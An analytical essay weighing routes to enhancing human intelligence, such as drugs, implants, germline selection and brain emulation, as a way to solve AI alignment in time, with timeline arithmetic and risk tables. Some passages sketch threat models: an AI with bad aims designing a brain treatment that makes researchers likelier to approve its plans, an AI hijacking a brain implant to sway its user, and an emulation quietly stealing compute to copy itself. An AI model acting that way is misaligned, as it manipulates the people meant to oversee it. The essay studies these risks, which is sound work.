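Value drift could begin with a small error in an emulation. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine. In a 2010 study of more than 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 percent of those taking such drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7 percent of the others. These people could still reason and hold a conversation, but they wanted different things. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine receptors might have the same kind of problem and still do well on every test of intelligence.

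Errors in modelling the hypothalamus may do even more harm. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group destroyed one small set of neurons there in mice, and the animals largely stopped caring for pups. Someone who got an equivalent group wrong in an emulation of a person might not notice for a long time. Eth is less worried, because brains tolerate small disturbances and psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. But psychologists developed their tests for people with ordinary brains, and a short test can't detect a change that takes months. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, one of its scientists sees no consensus on what would count as a "good enough" emulation.

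Even a perfect copy's values could change over time. If it worked for ten years at five times human speed, it would live through 50 years in very strange circumstances, and most people change over 50 years. Its keepers could restore it to a saved state every evening, but then it would forget the day's research. They could keep only its notes, or have an earlier copy judge whether a later one had changed for the worse. The earlier copy might not be able to tell whether the later one had become wiser or worse, especially if the later one had made itself much smarter.

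Some people's minds would also be poor choices to copy. Eth expected the public to insist on uploading unusually ethical people, at least at first. He also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that companies would copy whoever makes the most profitable worker. A forum writer pointed out that, since scanning destroys the brain and may fail, the first volunteers will tend to be people who accept large risks. Uploads that experiment on themselves will also tend to be those who don't mind creating damaged copies. Both tendencies would favour the wrong people for a job that calls for caution. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died would avoid the first problem but not the second.

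A bad upload could do more harm than a bad person because it could run fast and copy itself. Some supporters would therefore start by uploading more than ten different people, so that the others could restrain anyone who turned out to be dangerous. Jaan Tallinn told the 2019 workshop that there might be an "uncanny valley" of capable emulations that aren't quite human. If uploads could gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity, competition would favor those that did.

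Hardware would limit this at first. By the memo's estimate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, so an upload could hardly steal enough computing power to run a copy of itself without being noticed. This supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation is safer on slow computers, but the protection would weaken as chips improved or if someone found a way to run a brain with less computing power.

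The 2026 memo concludes that the safety case for emulations is weak. It argues that uploading could easily produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane, and that making an upload much smarter would be a bigger intervention than any drug. By the time uploads exist, AI developers will have put far more effort into inspecting and testing their own systems. That comparison assumes the effort will have worked, which the pessimists deny. If it fails, a flawed copy of a decent person might still be the safer choice.

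### Where the sides divide

People in this debate mostly agree that emulation is hard and that partial results will come first, but they disagree about whether those partial results would give AI developers something important that they would not soon have anyway. Byrnes thinks wiring maps would give developers very little.

In their exchange under Benson-Tilsen's essay, the two also disagreed about how much to trust that kind of judgement. Benson-Tilsen compared funding such research to shopping at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good deal somewhere but the buyer can't tell which car it is. Earlier safety researchers had promised to help alignment a lot and AI capabilities only a little, and he thinks the results were bad. Byrnes called this an overreaction. He thought the penalty for speeding up AGI should be "high but not infinite", and noted that Benson-Tilsen had co-written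 a well-known paper on logical reasoning that would fail such a strict test. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

How much risk of speeding up AGI is acceptable depends on what else might save people. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably, and he has little hope that today's researchers will solve alignment. Using what he called rough numbers, he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 percent chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes doesn't expect governments to stop basic AI research everywhere, so he thinks someone will have to solve alignment eventually. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AGI to get data that could take until 2040 or 2050 to collect and that smarter researchers would also need.

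AI developers can already download MICrONS, a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Byrnes thinks a larger map would teach them little more about how the cortex learns. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the existing map is "some kind of argument" for this, but says that human cortex might be different enough to give them new ideas.

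## Could any of these routes arrive in time?

A way of making researchers smarter can help with alignment only if they finish the work before someone builds AGI. Several things have to happen first, mostly in order. Scientists have to develop the method and test it on people, any enhanced children have to grow up, and the researchers have to learn to use their new abilities. A route arrives in time if:

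*D* + *H* + *G* + *L* + *R* ≤ *T* + *P*

All of these are in years:

- *D* is the time it takes to develop the method.
- *H* is the time for human trials.
- *G* is the time children need to grow up, which is zero for methods that work on adults.
- *L* is the time people need to learn to use the improvement.
- *R* is the time the enhanced researchers then need to solve alignment.
- *T* is the time until AGI if nobody slows it down.
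- *P* is the time that a pause (an enforced halt or long delay in building more capable AI) adds.

A stronger method helps mainly by shortening *R*. The objection that a method is "too weak" is therefore about *R*, and the objection that it is "too slow" is about the other terms on the left. Existing drugs make the first four terms almost zero, but they leave *R* about as long as it is for today's researchers, which the pessimists think is longer than anyone has. Germline methods might shorten *R* a great deal, but they have a large *G*.

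### Filling in the terms

Most of the entries below are guesses or forecasts. The measured ones concern childhood and methods that people can already use.

| Route | Development (*D*) | Human trials (*H*) | Growing up and learning (*G* + *L*) | Fair description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germline methods | About 10 years (guess) | 0 to 20 years (guess) | 15–20 years (measured) | Slow, with a fairly clear mechanism |
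| Adult gene editing | Decades, including trials (guess) | Included in development (guess) | Months or years (guess) | Perhaps no slower, but less likely to be strong |
| Existing drugs | None (measured) | Weeks or months (measured) | Almost none (measured) | Fast but weak |
| Existing brain stimulation | None (measured) | Days or weeks (measured) | About a week (measured) | Fast but weak |
| Implant with a million connections | 7–46 years (forecast) | 3 years or more (guess) | Months or years (guess) | Uncertain in both speed and strength |
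| Whole brain emulation | 13–38 years (forecast) | A year or more (guess) | Little, if the emulation can learn (guess) | Probably slower, and dangerous |
| Rationality training | None (measured) | About a year (measured) | Less than a week (measured) | Fast, with no measured gain in research |

Nobody can measure *R*, because nobody has solved alignment. Ten years is a convenient guess for a strong method.

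The figure of 15 years for growing up comes from Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic methods. It is optimistic even for a prodigy, since John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, began making important contributions at about 20. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's plan put the wait at 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen considers germline methods fairly close to feasible but gives no date, so the ten years for development is only a round number.

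Benson-Tilsen thinks germline methods can mostly skip trials of whether they raise intelligence, because the genetic data come from people who already carry the variants. Laboratories can test the remaining steps, which involve stem cells, fairly quickly and mostly in animals. A reader objected that small genetic effects may not keep adding up when one child has very many of them, and that side effects take decades to appear. If society agreed with the reader, it might wait for the first children to reach adulthood before allowing many more, which would add 20 years.

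New methods for adults can't skip this stage. There is no large group of people with already edited or rewired brains to study, and animals are little use for testing whether a person would think better. Benson-Tilsen points out that after trying a treatment on one volunteer and waiting a year, an experimenter has one data point. Ten rounds of experiments, each taking two years and building on the last, would take 20 years. With more money, researchers could run several such series at once, but they would still have to wait just as long for each volunteer's brain to adapt.

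For these reasons he expects strong methods for adults to take decades unless someone pays for a very large programme. If there were an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he would probably leave genetics to join it. He adds that he "could easily be wrong". His reasons are sensible, but his estimate of decades is a guess, because nobody has tried such a programme.

The wide range for implants comes from comparing Neuralink's plans with the field's long-term trend. Benson-Tilsen expects each tenfold increase in electrode count to take several years of research. Going from today's count of about a thousand to a million would take three such increases, or 9 to 15 years if each took three to five years.

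### Slower, or just less likely to work?

Drugs, stimulation and training are much faster than germline methods but seem too weak. Adult gene editing and implants avoid the wait of about 20 years for children to grow up, but nobody knows how to make them strong, and finding out could take just as long. Emulation is the only route that Benson-Tilsen says would take longer than germline methods, and that is not his main objection to it.

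The choice between a fast method that is unlikely to work and a slower one that is more likely to work depends on how soon AGI might arrive. Suppose that AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and that an adult method would solve the problem 15 years sooner than a germline one. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive during those extra 15 years is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent. The adult method is then the better choice if it is at least 46 percent as likely to work as the germline one.

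| Chance of AGI each year | How likely the adult method must be to work, relative to the germline method |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 86 percent |
| 5 percent | 46 percent |
| 10 percent | 21 percent |
| 20 percent | 4 percent |

This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen preferred different methods. In 2023 Yudkowsky thought genetically modified children would not have time to grow up, so he favored adult methods even if they were very unlikely to work. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI may well be decades away. He also doubts that adult methods would have a 15-year lead, and without a lead, all that matters is which method is more likely to work.

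The same reasoning fits the later shift to germline methods, because the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want would make AGI very unlikely in any given year.

### What did forecasters expect in late 2026?

In November 2026, some forecasters began to expect AGI much sooner. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Before METR's report, even the member of their group who expected the fastest progress had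 given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029.

They also estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will at least match top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Such a system would count as AGI.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that METR had measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still lack the data to match experts in other fields, and METR's report gives no evidence on whether it could match them. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speed-up.

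*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

These forecasts suggest three cases to compare. AGI arrives in one to three years in the short timeline and in 15 years in the medium one. The third case is a paused timeline, such as the one in *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, which also published the 2027 forecast. The plan describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

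A delay until 2040 would be far too short for germline methods, because even a child conceived today would be only about 13 by then. These methods would need about 40 years, with ten for development, 20 for the children to grow up and ten for research, so the table uses a pause long enough for this.

| Time available | Existing drugs, stimulation and training | Linking two brains | Other strong adult methods | Germline methods |
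|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 years | In time, but weak | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 15 years | In time, but weak | Just in time, on optimistic guesses | Too late unless development is very quick | Too late; the first children would be about 5 |
| 40 years, with a long pause | In time, but weak | In time, if it works | Probably in time, if any of them work | Just in time |

Of the routes that might produce a large gain, only linking two people's brains comes close to fitting the medium timeline. The link might need roughly 10,000 connections, which Neuralink plans to reach in 2027. Adding three years for trials, one for learning and ten for research gives a total of 15 years, with optimistic assumptions at every step.

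Even in the short timeline, a researcher could take a blood test, sleep more or attend a workshop. The pessimists would expect almost no benefit, because they don't think alignment is close to solved.

AE Studio set out in 2016 to spend the profits from its consulting work on brain-computer interfaces, partly so that more capable people could solve alignment. It later changed its plans because of "shortening timelines" and decided to expand its own technical work on alignment. It had not concluded that interfaces couldn't work, and it still hoped to use its experience with them in alignment research. It was also looking into simpler psychological methods and tools that might help researchers sooner.

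### Is it reasonable to expect AGI so soon?

Benson-Tilsen agrees that germline methods will be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But in *New cause area*, posted in March 2026, he says it doesn't make sense to be more than 80 percent confident that AGI will arrive that soon.

He mainly argues that AI systems got most of their abilities by learning from people's work. They are good at tasks for which there are many human examples, and they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. He thinks rapid progress of this kind is weak evidence that anyone has found all the ideas needed for a mind that can work things out for itself. He also doubts that AI will speed up the most important research much, because writing code is not what limits that research.

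*Do confident short timelines make sense?* records an earlier debate between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who put the chance of fast, open-ended self-improvement by 2029 at about 50 percent. Demski agreed that language models handled new problems badly, but he expected developers to fix such weaknesses one by one, since they can fail and try again, unlike people trying to align a superintelligence. He also pointed out that small language models had learned reasonably well from about as much text as a person encounters, so the need for huge amounts of data may not be permanent. He admitted that his forecast moved between years and decades depending on whom he had talked to recently.

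Some of the evidence in that debate is out of date. One of Demski's examples was that language models made basic mistakes when trying to prove new theorems, but AI systems now prove important ones. METR's estimate also counts against Benson-Tilsen's argument, because it suggests that AI is speeding up AI progress as a whole, not only the programming. His argument is now strongest in Tadepalli's version, that success at AI research may not carry over to everything else.

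Recent progress also supports shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. People with the best records at forecasting world events underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

Still, a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 leaves a 50 percent chance that it arrives later, which is enough for Benson-Tilsen's case for long-term work. He had already argued in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people should prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten.

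### How much does the plan depend on a pause?

Benson-Tilsen tries to show that slow methods are worth having even without a pause. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and that people could have a full solution after 40 years instead of 50. The gain is the probability that AGI would have arrived between those two dates:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052

That is about 5 percentage points less risk of extinction, assuming that AGI without a solution kills everyone. At 10 percent a year, the reduction is about 1 point.

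The November forecasts don't fit either of these steady rates, but they still leave a gain. If someone expects a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 5 percent in each later year, the gain would still be about 2.7 points. Its size depends on how likely AGI is to take several decades.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the solution is certain to work once it arrives. If enhanced people had only a one-in-five chance of finding one that works, the 5 points would become 1. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there is an 87 percent chance that it arrives before year 40. Without a pause, germline enhancement would therefore usually come too late, even on this fairly relaxed timeline.

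Benson-Tilsen accepts this, and calls a pause the top priority. He wants work on enhancement to start now because a pause only postpones the problem and may eventually fail. The inequality supports this, since shortening development by a year helps exactly as much as extending the pause by a year. If nobody makes progress on the left side during a pause, the world will be no safer when the pause ends.

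He also hopes that a believable plan to make people smarter would reduce the demand for AGI, since developers often justify their work by the abundance it could bring. This would increase *T* or *P* before any child had grown up. He expects the effect to be fairly small, because many developers also want money or status.

Depending on a pause is a serious weakness. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a 40-year plan needs a pause of about 39 years. Governments would have to keep it in force through many elections and several generations of cheaper computers. A strong adult method that took 20 years, including the research, would need a pause about half as long. That is a good reason to study adult methods during a pause, even if each is less likely to work.

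### How much safety would money buy?

The 2026 memo on emulation estimates what someone would get by spending $100 million on it before AGI. Its author assumes that emulation will arrive about 12 months after AGI. The estimate has four steps:

1. The money makes emulation arrive about 0.3 months sooner, because AI would soon redo most of the earlier work.
2. During a pause that might collapse at any time, those 0.3 months add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that emulations arrive before it does.
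3. There is a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to a pause.
4. In that case, having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying the last three figures (0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1) gives a reduction in risk of three in a million. The author thinks $10 million might be worth spending, but $1 billion would be a poor investment.

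In the second step, finishing emulation sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed during the days saved. This is unlikely if the pause is very stable, because emulation would arrive anyway, or very unstable, because the pause would collapse long before emulation was ready. The gain is largest if the pause is expected to last about as long as the emulation project, but even then finishing 0.3 months sooner would add only 0.9 percentage points to the chance that emulation arrives before the pause collapses.

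The numbers are mostly guesses, and the estimate does not cover the pessimists' plan, which is to pause before AGI, when people would have to do the research themselves over many years. $100 million might then save much more than nine days. Spending it could also do harm if Benson-Tilsen is right that partial emulations would help AI developers.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that germline methods would reduce risk by about 1 percentage point, which looks more than 3,000 times as large as the reduction from saving 0.3 months. Most of the difference comes from the time saved, since his estimate is for saving ten years, which is 400 times as long. But he doesn't say what saving ten years would cost, so a donor can't use his figure to work out how much a given sum would reduce risk.

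His other argument for funding is that very few people work on the problem. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up intelligence amplification. A newcomer can probably make more difference in a tiny field, if its methods can work in time.

### Could AI develop the enhancements?

If AI can soon do years of research in months, it might shorten development enough to change which routes could arrive in time. AE Studio suggested using advanced AI to automate work on brain-computer interfaces, then using the interfaces to make alignment researchers much more capable. It thought this might be safer than having AI do the alignment research, because making people more capable does not also make AI more capable.

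A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* made a similar suggestion and was surprised that the *Overview* didn't list it. Benson-Tilsen answered that AI might help with parts of the research, but that people probably don't need to wait for it and would still have plenty to do themselves. He added that speeding up AI to get this help sooner seemed bad, though the reader had only said that better AI was coming anyway.

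AI would help some routes more than others. It could design electrodes, search for drugs or find better ways to deliver gene editors, all of which would reduce *D*. It can't make a child grow up in two years, so adult methods suit this plan better. Those would still need trials, and Benson-Tilsen expects each experiment on an adult brain to take at least months.

The AI has to be good enough to do this research but not yet dangerous. If Lifland and colleagues are right, only months may separate an AI that excels at AI research from one that matches experts at everything. The gap could be much longer if Tadepalli is right, which would give people time to use the first kind before the second arrives. If the gap is short, they would need a pause that holds AI at a useful level for years.

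People would also need to trust the AI's work, though they could check some of it themselves, for example by counting how many neurons a new electrode kills or how many cells a gene editor reaches. It is much harder to check whether a change to someone's brain has improved their judgement without changing their values. An AI with bad aims could design a treatment that made researchers cleverer on every test but also more inclined to approve its plans. To rule that out, people would have to understand the treatment themselves or already know that the AI was trustworthy, but they want smarter researchers largely because they don't know how to make a trustworthy AI.

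## Would smarter people lower the danger, and does the route matter?

An enhanced researcher could use the extra ability to build AGI instead of aligning it. Several people raised this with Benson-Tilsen, who had taken it for granted that more human intelligence is good. In November 2025 he made the case for enhancement in a blog post under the name tsvibt. Two months later he made the case against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He does not believe all the arguments in the second essay, but says some give him "real pause".

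### Why it might help

One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments uses a test from Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the danger from AI, and it would be a coincidence if today's level were the safest, so a higher level is probably safer. Benson-Tilsen's second essay includes the counterargument that laws, schools and regulators have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could weaken a society's control over dangerous technology.

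He also argues that good results take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes a surgeon's knowledge. Similarly, he thinks an AI that causes havoc is much easier to make than one that does lasting good, so extra intelligence should matter more for making the good one.

He hopes that smarter heads of AI companies would realise they are building something lethal and stop. There is some evidence against this. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and their companies went on building more capable systems. They might stop if they thought catastrophe was nearly certain, but they already understand the basic worry. A social version of the argument seems more plausible. AI researchers can now tell themselves that their critics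 are less smart or know less about AI, and that would be harder to do if most of the smartest people alive disagreed with them.

### Why it might hurt

Enhancement would most help research that depends on difficult ideas. In AI, TsviBT expects this to be blue-sky work on new kinds of algorithm, more than huge training runs. Small groups can do such work on ordinary computers, so it is hard to police. Enhancement would help regulation less, because regulation depends on explaining the danger, negotiating, and giving officials and voters time to make up their minds. This complicates the pessimists' plan, because a pause can close data centres but is least able to stop the research that enhancement would help most.

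In a race, enhancement would do harm even if it sped up AGI and alignment research equally. Suppose AGI is 10 years away and solving alignment would take 40. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives in 5 years and alignment takes 20, so AGI still comes first and everyone has five fewer years. If a pause holds AGI back completely, the same boost shortens alignment work by 20 years without bringing AGI closer. That fits the plan on the If Anyone Builds It website, which puts halting AI development first.

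Benson-Tilsen doubts that smarter people would help AI development and alignment equally. AI developers can test ideas on working systems, combine one discovery with others and divide the work among many people. In alignment, the most important problems may appear only in a real AGI, and researchers have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can search in the right place. He concludes that having more somewhat clever people helps AI development, while alignment benefits mainly from extremely clever people.

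If so, the size of the gain matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that AI development can use anyone above IQ 130 and that alignment needs people 7 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows what a bell curve predicts if everyone on Earth gained the same amount.

| Gain for everyone | People above IQ 130 | People above +7 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 million | Probably none |
| 1 SD | 1.3 billion | About 8 |
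| 3 SDs | 6.7 billion | About 250,000 |

A gain of 1 SD would make potential AI developers seven times as common and produce about eight people able to solve alignment. A gain of 3 SDs would make the developers 37 times as common, but would also create a large alignment field where none was possible before. On these assumptions, the worst method is a weak one that everyone uses. But blue-sky AI research may also need very rare ability, in which case strong methods would not have this advantage over weak ones.

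Nobody has shown that exceptional intelligence would help more with alignment than with building AGI. In *If AI is naturally far more difficult than intelligence enhancement*, an older forum exchange, a sceptic asked for evidence that researchers as able as John von Neumann would be at least twice as likely to make an AGI safe, if they built one. Someone replied, without giving evidence, that such people would notice if the risk was unacceptable and look for a more indirect way to a good outcome.

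That reply assumes that judgement improves with intelligence. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay doubted this because, by their estimate, about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. Most of those people have probably never studied the question, so their absence is weak evidence of what they would conclude. But it does suggest that very clever people don't reliably choose to work on the problem the pessimists consider most urgent.

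### Are enhanced people easier to trust than AI?

Millidge (2025) argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Developers can pause, copy and edit an AI, restore an earlier version and monitor much of its reasoning, but nobody can do these things with a person. Clever sociopaths can hide their intentions, and power tends to corrupt people who started out decent. Millidge adds that people vary, so society would have to align every enhanced person, while AI developers need to align only one set of weights.

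*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, predicts that slightly altered people who grow up in ordinary societies will have fairly ordinary values. They would belong to many families and countries, so no single company would control them, and governments would have time to respond. One commenter on it would accept 1 percent of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the others could restrain them.

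Seen this way, the variation among people that worries Millidge is partly a safeguard, because different people usually have different flaws, while copies of a flawed AI all share the same one. The safeguard would be weaker if, as Benson-Tilsen fears, the first enhanced people formed a close group that made the same mistakes.

Millidge is writing about using genetic selection to produce huge numbers of children. Most non-genetic methods start with an adult, whose past conduct others can judge. *If Anyone Builds It* says people have some chance of telling who is actually kind. Being able to judge people beforehand seems a real advantage of adult methods, but only if the treatment doesn't change their character. A comment on *Biological superintelligence* warns that an upgrade could have a stronger effect than any psychoactive drug.

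### Who would get each method first?

Benson-Tilsen mostly discusses enhancement in general, so the comparison between routes is partly inference. *Cause Area*, a 2022 essay on which brain technologies to develop first, provides some of the missing detail.

| Route | Who would probably get it first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Anyone with a prescription or a supplier, including AI company staff | Inference |
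| Outside stimulation | Anyone who can buy or build a device | *Cause Area*, on ultrasound |
| Implants | Patients, then a few healthy people willing to have surgery | *Cause Area* for slow uptake; the rest is inference |
| Emulation | Whoever could pay for the chips, perhaps AI companies | Inference |
| Germline methods | Children, who would start work about 20 years later | Millidge and Benson-Tilsen |

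Far more people develop AI than work on alignment, so most of the benefit of a cheap drug would go to AI development. Existing drugs do so little for capable people that the harm is probably small too. According to a commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, everything beyond stimulants and direct-current stimulation is expensive and restricted to medical trials. A strong new pill would be much more worrying. A gene or cell therapy might be too, because *Cause Area* suggests that individuals could copy some of these therapies at home with mail-order equipment.

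Implants would spread more slowly. *Cause Area* estimates, from the history of brain technologies and consumer products, an average of 30 years between the first demonstration in people and widespread use. About 40,000 people received deep brain stimulators in the first ten years after US approval. Slow adoption would keep the number of enhanced people small, but AI companies could afford the operations more easily than most alignment groups.

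Genetically selected children could not affect AI development until they grew up. If a pause lasted that long, they would choose their own careers, and Benson-Tilsen worries that money would draw many of them into AI. The prospect of enhanced people could do harm much sooner, because AI companies and governments might hurry if they expected such people to overtake them or stop them.

### What would the person risk?

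The entries below are partly inference, since nobody has tried the stronger methods on healthy people.

| Route | Main danger to the person | Can one undo it? | Who consents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs and outside stimulation | Side effects, including rare seizures | Usually; the effect wears off | The adult |
| Drugs that reopen childhood learning | Lost memories or skills | Perhaps not | The adult |
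| Implants | Bleeding, infection, changed mood | Partly; one can switch them off | The adult |
| Added brain tissue | Harmful connections or growths | Probably not | The adult |
| Emulation | Death of a living donor; a faulty copy | No, for the donor | The donor, beforehand |
| Germline methods | Unforeseen effects throughout life | No | The parents |

In 2012 Ludvic Zrinzo and colleagues reviewed operations that reach deep into the brain, such as those for placing stimulators, and found that bleeding caused permanent damage or death in about 1 percent of patients. At that rate, giving implants to one of Yudkowsky's clusters of 64 people would have a nearly even chance of killing or permanently harming at least one. Healthy researchers might do better than those patients, and electrodes near the surface of the brain may be safer.

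Changes in personality raise a harder problem. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease, whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. Without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on. They could ask him in his unaltered state only because the stimulator could be switched off. If grafted tissue or a drug that rewires the brain changed someone's values, that person might sincerely approve of the change, and doctors would have no way to consult the person as they were before.

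A further danger of implants that write to the brain, *Cause Area* warns, is that an AI could take one over to influence the user. This would matter especially for someone whose job is to judge whether an AI is safe. An implant that only reads signals would avoid most of the problem.

In the discussion under *New cause area*, Riccardo Zucco suggested putting effort into adult methods too, because adults can choose for themselves. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but said that the possible methods are speculative and some are quite dangerous. His example was a drug that removes the perineuronal nets from the brain regions used for abstract thought. Testing it on a person could damage their mind. Testing it on a chimpanzee might show that the animal got better at fishing for termites, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the drug would give people better ideas.

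An adult can consent to a non-genetic treatment, but nobody can predict much about what it will do. Parents who choose gene variants for a child can consult data on adults who carry them, but the child can't consent.

An adult's consent may also be less free than it looks. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might accept almost any operation, and someone whose colleagues all have implants might feel unable to refuse one. Benson-Tilsen fears that people who enhance themselves will tend to be reckless or overconfident, which are bad traits in an alignment researcher.

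### What do regulators require?

In 2025, US rules did not forbid testing a drug or device for enhancement. The law covers products meant to affect any function of the body, so a company can't avoid it by not mentioning disease. *Cause Area* appears to be mistaken in saying that a company can, although dietary supplements do have looser rules.

Before giving a new drug to volunteers, a developer had to send the FDA safety data and a trial plan, then wait 30 days in case the agency objected. A trial of a risky implant needed the FDA's approval. For less risky devices, and for many experiments with drugs already on sale, an ethics board's approval was usually enough.

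The board had to find the risks reasonable compared with the benefit to the volunteers and the value of the knowledge gained. Healthy people routinely take part in early drug trials, but brain surgery on a healthy person would be much harder to justify. Under the rules, boards were also not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research, so a board would have had no reason to ask whether a treatment might speed up AGI.

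Some rules were stricter. In 2022 the European Union put brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes in its highest-risk class of devices. In 2015 the US Congress barred the FDA from considering trials that involve heritable changes to human embryos, and renewed the ban every year for the next decade.

### Could only alignment researchers have it?

Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access to enhancement is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He says people would be justified in objecting if a small group kept such a useful technology for itself. The objection is strongest for embryo screening, which parents already use to lower their children's risk of disease. He therefore assumes that anyone can have the enhancement when he weighs the arguments. This assumption makes it harder to show that enhancement reduces the danger.

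Others have suggested partial limits, but none looks likely to keep a successful method away from AI companies for long. One suggestion is that only people devoted to making AI safe would accept a method with a serious side effect, such as a 10 percent chance of cancer, but people devoted to building AI might be just as willing. Zucco suggested subsidising enhancement for people who also accept a moral upgrade, such as greater empathy. No such upgrade exists, and he admits it would be hard to decide who defines moral improvement.

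*Cause Area* recommends a patent pool, in which inventors license their patents together, and estimates that starting one would cost less than $100,000. The pool is meant to stop large companies from blocking useful technology, but the owners could in principle also refuse to license the technology to AI companies. Patents last only about 20 years, though, and would do little to stop someone from copying a drug at home.

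Implants would probably be the easiest method to restrict, because each user needs a device from the manufacturer and a surgeon to fit it. If regulators agreed, a trial could recruit only alignment researchers, and nobody else would have the implant until the trial ended. After that, its developers would have much less control. A commenter called titotal made this point to Benson-Tilsen about genetic methods, arguing that voters in a democracy, or a handful of people in a dictatorship, decide how a technology is used.
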